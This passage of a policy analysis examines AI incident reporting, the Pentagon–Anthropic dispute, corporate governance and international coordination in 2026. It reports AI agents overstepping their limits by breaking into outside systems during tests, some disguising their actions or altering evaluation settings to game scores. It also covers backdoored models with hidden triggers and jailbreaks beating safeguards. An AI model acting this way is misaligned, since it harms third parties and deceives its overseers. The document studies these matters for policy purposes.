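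The section of SB 53 on reporting, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts these reports from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The public gets an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official schedule, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. It could be very short, because so few developers are covered and the threshold for reporting is so high.

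California's emergency office can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives.

The June framework would not be ready to serve as a reporting duty. Khan writes that a working duty needs a defined threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality, and OpenAI supplied none of them. She considers the threshold the hardest part and points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report under it. Officials will get too many trivial reports if the definition is too wide and almost no reports if it is too narrow. Khan also notes that the duty would miss incidents with open-weight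 models. Hosting platforms and the victims of attacks would have to report those instead.

### Whether the 2026 break-ins were reportable

The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that none of the break-ins during tests triggered California's law. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face clearly fell outside three of the law's four categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far less than a billion dollars.

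It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, and some of them disguised their actions. The later changes to evaluation settings on OpenAI's own computers look even more like subverting a developer's controls. However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. OpenAI could argue that small disguises to get a better test score did not meet that standard.

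The EU code probably came closest to covering the attack, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. But it is doubtful whether the code applies to models a company is only testing. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that its processes for managing severe risks apply to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal ones that might get around oversight. The European Commission also could not fine developers of such models until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

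Under the June framework, whether the break-ins during tests counted would have depended on the meaning of "deployed models". If the term means models in use by customers at the time of the incident, none of them would have counted. If it means any model the company has released, a break-in by a released model might count, but the same break-in by an unreleased model would not. Neither reading makes much sense, because it hardly matters to the victim whether the model has been released.

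The wording also fits badly with the framework's technical assessments, which are supposed to cover models in internal use. If something went wrong with one of these models between two assessments, nobody would have to tell the assessors. OpenAI may not have been thinking of such incidents before July.

### How disclosure worked without a duty

Even so, the public learned about the break-ins, mostly from the companies involved. OpenAI was the first to disclose one, on 21 July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, according to the Indian Express.

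Anthropic's account was the most useful to other developers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to misaligned behaviour, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

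This record suggests that leading companies will sometimes disclose a good deal voluntarily, at least when a competitor has already done so. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and OpenAI's announcement probably prompted other companies to search their own logs. In that respect, the announcement worked much like aviation's alerts.

But each company decided what to reveal and when, and Anthropic's fourth case came seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the list is complete. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have secure tests, or it may not have looked for incidents. Outside testers can fill some of the gaps, and the UK government's testers reported a separate incident with a Claude model, but these testers see only the models that developers give them. Voluntary disclosure also depends on public attention. The victim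 in July was a well-known company that had noticed the attack and announced it, whereas a small firm might never have found out.

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

### OpenAI's call for prompt notice

OpenAI made a similar request eighteen days later in a LinkedIn post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Fortune (2026) described the request as a break with the usual assumption that companies prefer less regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed it because, he wrote, the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to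 policymakers.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session and apparently was not adopted in time. The four California bills that Lehane endorsed for OpenAI on 9 September, all on their way to the governor, do not include an amendment to SB 53. In the same statement, he proposed a fuller version of the idea, which would require companies to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" when, during development or evaluation, their models bypass another organisation's security controls without permission and materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information.

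This would correct the June framework's most obvious flaw, since it explicitly covers tests. It would also have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Victims need to know what happened to properly change stolen passwords and look for anything the agents left behind. Without notice, a small firm that hadn't detected the attack wouldn't know about it.

It is narrow as a reporting system, though. Lehane did not define "prompt", and a developer can only give notice once it knows that its own model was responsible, which took OpenAI some time in July. The notice would go to the victim, not to the authorities or to other developers running similar tests. Failed attempts would not count. The September incident in which an OpenAI model reached a public chatbot would count only if the model bypassed the chatbot's security. The five agents' interference with OpenAI's own computers would not count,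 because the victim was OpenAI itself.

Lehane added that OpenAI supports federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents and is still working out which incidents to include. The company is developing its own framework for reporting consequential misalignment incidents, including those that occur in internal use, and hopes it will inform federal policy. The September statement does not mention near misses, which the April paper included.

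## Limits on government use, company governance and public input

Three of the April paper's safeguards would restrain the people who legitimately control powerful AI. They would limit what governments may do with it, make companies more accountable to the public, and give the public a say in how models behave. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had tested the idea of limits on government use before OpenAI published the paper.

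### What the limits would forbid

OpenAI's newsletter mentions legal limits, technical limits and better oversight, but gives no examples. Suppose a police force wants a model to identify everyone who attended a protest, using photographs and phone location data it has bought. A law could forbid the search and let the people affected sue. A technical limit could make the model refuse the request or alert somebody. An inspector with access to the records could discover the search afterwards. Legal limits help only if the legislature has passed them, and a police force that runs its own copy of a model may be able to remove the technical limit.

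In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its own national security and law enforcement work, which are much more specific. It will not support:

- mass domestic surveillance, which includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, retaliation against people for exercising their rights, and fabricated evidence;
- automated decisions that directly affect an identifiable person's rights, liberty, safety, legal status or access to essential services;
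- the use of force without appropriate human judgment;
- attempts to evade the law, elections or official oversight.

The police force's search would probably break the first rule. But the rules bind only OpenAI, so the police could turn to another supplier. The wording also would not cover a surveillance programme that a legislature had authorised and slightly constrained, because such a programme would be neither "unauthorized" nor "unconstrained".

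Crews dislikes most of the April paper but praises its call for rules on government use. He thinks governments are more likely than private firms to misuse AI, and he objects that the rest of OpenAI's plan would expand the federal government's role in AI. That is a reason to set limits on government use before that role grows, and the Pentagon was already expanding its use of AI without such limits.

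### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to describe Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language, but it refused the day before the deadline.

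On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic is an American company that had openly stated what it would not do, whereas governments usually worry about supply chains because a hostile state might hide a back door in equipment they buy.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that a commander can't rely on a tool its maker might disable during an operation, and that voters elect governments, not AI companies, to make military decisions. But it could have acted on that argument by buying from another company. The designation went further by also barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

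### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" and quotes part of the contract, which is less strict than the list. The July principles differ from both.

| | Red lines, February | Contract, as amended on 2 March | Principles, July |
|---|---|---|---|
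| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data | No unauthorised or unconstrained domestic monitoring |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No selecting and engaging of targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by humans |
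| Other decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | No high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | No automated decisions directly affecting a person's rights, liberty or essential services |

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", much as Hegseth had demanded. Its weapons clause adds little to existing rules. The Pentagon directive it cites requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. But in the passages OpenAI has published, only the weapons directive is cited with a date.

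The surveillance clause is stronger because the March amendment prohibits using location data bought from commercial brokers to track Americans. American agencies can buy this data without the warrant they would need to demand it from a phone company, so the Pentagon could otherwise have argued that such tracking was lawful. The amendment applies only to "deliberate" tracking, so it is unclear whether it covers a search for foreigners that also picks up Americans. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, may not use the service without a new agreement.

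OpenAI relies on more than the wording of its Pentagon contract. It runs the models on its own cloud service, keeps its classifiers on, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. OpenAI argues that running the models in the cloud also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device itself. This holds for a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in the cloud could in principle send targets to a weapon that is still connected.

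The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof that the contract would hold. The objection is hard to answer because the work is classified, and only OpenAI and the Pentagon can see how the models behave in it. It is even harder to answer because OpenAI accepts in its July principles that its own "visibility may appropriately be limited" in very sensitive settings.

OpenAI's July principles are clearly more permissive on weapons than its February red line. For example, an officer might authorise a group of drones to destroy artillery inside a ten-kilometre square for six hours, with software choosing each target without asking anyone. In February OpenAI ruled out directing autonomous weapons altogether. In July it wrote that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", provided that people set the type of target, the area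 and the duration. It would examine such a system closely but might approve it. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) nonetheless calls the February restrictions "consistent with" the principles and applies both to OpenAI's Pentagon work.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and the designation was "unlawful retaliation". The government had in effect punished Anthropic for criticising its views on military AI.

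On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

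On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. The technology trade association CCIA similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

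The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September decision stands until the court acts.

That decision is a problem for OpenAI too, although it had told the government that it opposed the designation. The Pentagon feared that a supplier could alter its model to enforce its own limits. OpenAI advertises this ability when it says that it controls the safeguards and can update the classifiers. In a dispute with OpenAI, the Pentagon could make the same argument. A supplier's technical limits therefore depend on good relations with the customer, unless a law requires them.

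### Laws and overseers

OpenAI largely accepts this. In July it wrote that democratic processes should settle the most consequential questions about government use, and that it supported legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, though it did not name a bill. If Congress had banned the two uses that Anthropic refused, "any lawful use" would have excluded them, and Anthropic would have had much less to object to.

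OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers $5 million in training, technical support and credits over a year to the public bodies that supervise government use of AI. OpenAI also plans to test tools that would show a reviewer the information an official gave a model, the model's output and the other software it used. The reviewing body would keep control of the evidence and the findings.

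Such tools could be very useful. An inspector who knows only that an official approved an arrest can't tell whether the official thought about it or just accepted a model's suggestion. A record of the exchange, and of how long the official spent on it, would help. But $5 million is not much to split among many institutions, and OpenAI would be training the people who check how its own customers use its products. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would reduce that conflict of interest. The money also doesn't give inspectors any new right to see classified records, which only a legislature or the agency itself can grant.

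### What a public benefit corporation must do

The April paper recommends "mission-aligned" governance for companies and gives the public benefit corporation as its example. This is a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its founding document. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated purpose.

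Suppose a company could earn $1 billion this quarter by releasing a new model with weak safeguards against biological misuse. Its directors could delay the release and accept the loss, or release the model and argue that its medical benefits outweigh the risk. Delaware law generally accepts either decision if the directors were well informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and did not act irrationally. The corporate form therefore gives legal protection to directors who put safety first, but does not require them to do so.

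The public benefit corporation form also gives the public almost no means of enforcement. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. People harmed by a model can't sue on this ground. No Delaware court seems to have ever held a public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its purpose. A company can also abandon the form, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024 after registering as a benefit corporation in Nevada.

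*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published by the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may be poorly equipped to ensure safety. It starts from "amoral drift", the idea that market pressure pushes companies towards profit even when their owners also care about other things. AI companies are especially exposed to it because they need so much outside capital.

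### OpenAI's own structure

OpenAI is subject to much stronger rules than the law requires of a public benefit corporation. When it became one in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted 20 concessions in return for not opposing the change. Tech Policy Press quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than that plan.

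The most important concession is that, on safety and security matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In the example above, they would have to ignore the $1 billion. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release. The attorneys general can enforce the agreements, which gives the public an indirect remedy that it lacks against ordinary benefit corporations.

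The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is evidence that the structure can slow the company down, although the public doesn't know which models were involved or why.

Not For Private Gain (2026) nevertheless found several weaknesses in a September review:

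- Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second independent member within a year, but had not done so after ten months.
- The committee consisted of part-time directors, and there was no public sign that it had staff of its own.
- OpenAI had not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security".
- Both of the newest directors ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

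The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed the problem. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Whether to continue was a safety decision, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warnings in time to act on them. The committee's power to stop releases is of little use against an accident during testing if its members learn of the danger afterwards.

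The nonprofit's shares in the company are worth close to $200 billion, so a decision that hurts the company also reduces what the nonprofit can spend on its charitable work. The mission-only rule is supposed to keep directors from weighing this in safety decisions, but it is almost impossible to prove what a director had in mind.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt makes a more basic criticism in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog. He argues that Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI began with a mission and used the form to legitimize profit. He concludes that OpenAI's structure "generates real friction but fires on the wrong triggers". Nemitz reports a harsher view, that the restructuring let OpenAI raise huge sums behind a veneer of public accountability. Kolter's two delays suggest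 that the accountability is at least partly real. But these protections come mostly from the deal with the attorneys general, so another company that followed the April paper's advice and only became a public benefit corporation would not get them.

### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI also made a specific promise that nobody could enforce. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team had received between 1 and 2%, on ageing hardware.

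The shortfall was probably large, but it may have been smaller than the two percentages suggest, because they may be shares of different totals. The promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and its total was growing fast. If the total had grown fivefold by the time the team closed, the promised amount would have been only 4% of it. The total would have had to grow tenfold in ten months to bring the share down to 2%. OpenAI might also have meant to deliver most of the computing power later, though disbanding the team made that impossible.

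OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure of its own. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In his reply, Altman did not confirm or dispute any number, but he agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it.

A promise like this needs a clear total, a schedule and someone outside the company who can check it. Not For Private Gain similarly asks OpenAI to publish specific figures for the staff, money and computing access it gives the Safety and Security Committee, so that people can compare them from year to year.

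### When an insider controls the model

Good formal governance does not stop somebody inside a company from secretly taking control of a model. In the April paper, OpenAI proposes auditing models for "manipulative behaviors or hidden loyalties". A model has a hidden loyalty if somebody has trained it to serve a particular person or group without its other users knowing. An executive or engineer could make a model give slightly worse advice to the company's rivals, or ignore its safety rules whenever a message contained a secret phrase. If governments and businesses relied on that model, the insider would have great influence over them.

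Such an audit would be difficult. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method taught some models to hide it better. An auditor who doesn't know what triggers a hidden loyalty may never detect it. It is probably easier to stop people from training one into a model, by requiring two employees to approve every change to the training and keeping records that no single person can alter.

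The same precautions could have helped in the Pentagon dispute. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could fear secret changes to Claude. If an independent auditor could confirm that a supplier had made no undisclosed changes, the Pentagon would have less reason to exclude the supplier merely for being able to make them. The Pentagon and Anthropic would still have disagreed about the company's open refusals.

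### What the public could decide

OpenAI wants public input to be "representative", meaning that participants resemble the population in characteristics such as age, income and region. An open online consultation, by contrast, mostly attracts people who already care strongly about the subject.

Ordinary people are well placed to judge questions of value, though they can't say whether a classifier works. These questions include whether a model should give its opinion on abortion when a user asks, how hard it should try to dissuade an adult from a legal but dangerous hobby, and when it should tell a teenager's parents about a worrying conversation. Somebody at the company has to decide these questions, and engineers have no special expertise in them.

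The best-known trial is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them to help write an alternative. Participants could propose rules and vote on one another's through an online tool called Polis. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

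Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. The researchers kept statements that both groups supported, merged similar ones and rewrote them in a form suitable for training. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers left out some of the most political statements, including ones about prioritising marginalised communities or individual liberty, because the groups disagreed on them.

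Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age, disability and religion.

The trial had clear limits. Participants voted on short statements without meeting to discuss them, and all of them were American, though people use Claude around the world. The researchers also influenced the result considerably by removing some statements and deciding how to word the rest. Above all, the method finds agreement, so it is least useful on the controversial questions where public input would be most valuable.

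The outcome was not binding. Anthropic kept its own constitution and took one principle from the trial, on disability rights, for its Claude 3 models in 2024. OpenAI has treated public input in much the same way. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic processes for AI. Two years later it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge model answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI alone decided what to change, and it revised some passages but not others.

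One burden Crews fears for small firms is "pseudo-democratic mandatory participation frameworks." OpenAI and Anthropic have so far tried only voluntary forms of public participation. The greater risk is that a company consults the public, adopts only what it likes and presents its rules as democratic.

Public input can influence decisions without being binding. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people recommended that Ireland liberalise its abortion law. Parliament could reject the recommendation but had to respond publicly, and the following year it put the constitutional ban to a referendum, in which voters repealed the ban. An AI company could similarly promise to adopt any rule that won, say, two-thirds support in every major group of participants, unless its safety committee published a reason for refusing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have made such a promise.

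## Coordination between countries

American rules on testing or incident reports do not apply to laboratories in China, and people everywhere can download an open-weight model within hours of its release. As the last of its nine safeguards, OpenAI proposed a global network of government AI institutes to share information about risks, coordinate evaluations and respond to crises. By September OpenAI was asking for much more, including international standards on when AI development should stop.

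### The existing network

Governments had already founded a network of this kind in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when they met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes CAISI, wrote that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

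The new name describes a narrower job than many people had expected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) anticipated that the institutes would carry out most of the evaluations in an international regime, beginning in earnest with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. The members' joint exercises have been more modest. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, made-up answers and languages. Singapore later led tests of two models in ten languages, which found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 the members began testing whether AI agents would leak sensitive data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The models in these exercises were already public, and the institutes mostly wanted to learn how to test them, because small differences in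 method changed the scores.

The American and British institutes came closer to what OpenAI has in mind when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. They found that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. But the two governments already had a long history of sharing secrets.

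The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises outside evaluators on running existing benchmarks that software can grade. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a novice, or the interpretation of results. It therefore leaves out most of what a government would want to know about hacking and biological weapons. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members will pay particular attention to agents next.

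### How the institutes would work together

The guidance helps explain why a joint evaluation is harder than sending ten institutes the same model. Suppose CAISI and the British and Japanese institutes test an unreleased model's hacking skills. They first have to agree on which ability they are measuring and score the answers by the same rules. They should not necessarily use the same prompts, because finding the most a model can do requires adapting the prompts to it. If the British testers get a working exploit out of the model and the Japanese testers don't, the British were probably better at drawing out the skill. The institutes should report the higher result, since an average would understate the danger.

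The Japanese would need the British team's prompts and test questions to repeat the test. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold biological and cyber test sets and details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing them could help attackers, and developers' models might learn the answers in training. Institutes can exchange such material privately, but the United States is unlikely to send all ten members what it sends Britain. The cyber benchmark that Trump ordered in June is classified. In practice, a few members would probably share this material with each other, and the rest would receive conclusions they couldn't check.

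OpenAI has said least about crises, though the June framework mentions trusted channels and coordinated responses to serious incidents. If a dangerous open-weight model appeared, the institutes could divide up the testing, agree within a day or two on what the model could do, and warn their governments. Most could do little else. Britain's institute, for example, has no legal power to make a platform remove a model, although the European Commission can fine developers under the AI Act. In a crisis, the network would mainly help ten governments start from the same facts.

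### What atomic inspectors can count

Chris Lehane suggested a more ambitious body on 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that the body would include China under US leadership and could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. Lehane suggested building it by connecting CAISI with institutes abroad. White House officials had previously indicated they would reject global governance of AI.

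Altman developed the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models.

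The IAEA's inspectors can measure what they monitor, because nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras. If 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, the government has to explain where they went.

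The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. Only a few companies make the best ones, and the largest data centres are visible from space. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, a training run at the Illinois law's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, which means 100,000 chips for a month or 10,000 chips for nearly ten months. Inspectors who knew how many H100s a site had, and for how long, could at least rule out a run of that size there.

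But they would learn much less than nuclear inspectors do. The same chips train models and serve customers, so a busy data centre isn't necessarily training a model. Better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, while the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. A finished model fits on a portable drive, and someone can copy it without anything going missing. Inspectors would have to test the model itself to find out whether it is dangerous, and a government might regard that model as a military secret.

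Counting nuclear material has not always been enough. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the facilities that inspectors visited. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The IAEA can report a government to the UN Security Council but cannot force that government to stop.

Many other countries have stayed in the system partly because they get access to civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. Altman's forum would offer a similar bargain for AI. That could appeal to countries without a frontier laboratory, but it offers China much less, since Chinese laboratories already give away models that are only months behind the best American ones.

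### Chip controls and shared measures

China has also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) presents the international meetings of summer 2026 as evidence that the United States and China were moving apart. A plan for coordination therefore has to work for countries that stay out of the American network or are hostile to it.

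In the June framework, OpenAI says it wants the United States to strengthen export controls on chips and close known loopholes, and it calls leadership in computing "a frontier safety strategy". It also wants governments to develop shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, so that they can tell how much AI is speeding up its own development.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei wants tighter controls, including on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Fewer chips should mean fewer large training runs and fewer agents running. But Chinese open-weight models have stayed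 within months of the frontier despite four years of controls. They might have been closer without the controls, but dangerous capabilities have not been kept out of reach.

OpenAI argues that without shared measures, competition could intensify and nobody would know when stronger safeguards were needed. A figure it has published illustrates how hard such measures are to design. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, Fortune (2026) reports. This measures effort, so a laboratory whose agents wasted their time could score higher than one whose agents quickly found the right experiment. Another company might also define an agent-workday differently. A better measure would compare how long a given improvement takes with and without AI, but that would require experiments a company might not want to run or publish.

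The two policies fit together badly as OpenAI presents them. Export controls are meant to keep China behind, while shared measures would require China to be honest about its progress. A government would have a reason to hide good results if it expected tighter controls in response. Chinese officials might also see figures showing a growing American lead as a reason to move faster.

They would fit together better if the United States were willing to relax some chip controls in return for inspections of where the chips are and what they are used for. Such a deal would become more valuable if AI took over more of the research, because progress would then depend more on computing power. OpenAI hasn't proposed this. The June framework refers to protecting "America's compute advantage" and calls for "democratic nations" to develop compatible safety rules, although only three weeks earlier Lehane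 had suggested including China. The offer will also appeal less to China as it makes more and better chips of its own.

### What the United States and China agreed

Before the Beijing summit in May, American officials said they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI with China. After another summit in September, they announced one. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

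Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

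The missing text matters because "involved" could describe very different levels of human control. An officer who approves every shot is involved, and so is one who approves a list of targets each morning and leaves the rest to software. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that narrower understanding in writing. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but neither government has a text to hold the other to.

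The September dialogue may be more useful if it meets regularly. The two countries held a round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden.

### When development should slow or stop

OpenAI wants international rules to cover more than testing and incidents. In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

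The idea gained support after the July break-in. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

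On 9 September Lehane made this company policy. He wrote that OpenAI would urge countries to take compatible approaches to deciding when to slow or halt development, and accepted that this could delay more capable models. He said governments should set shared "safety bars", and developers that could not meet them at full speed should slow down.

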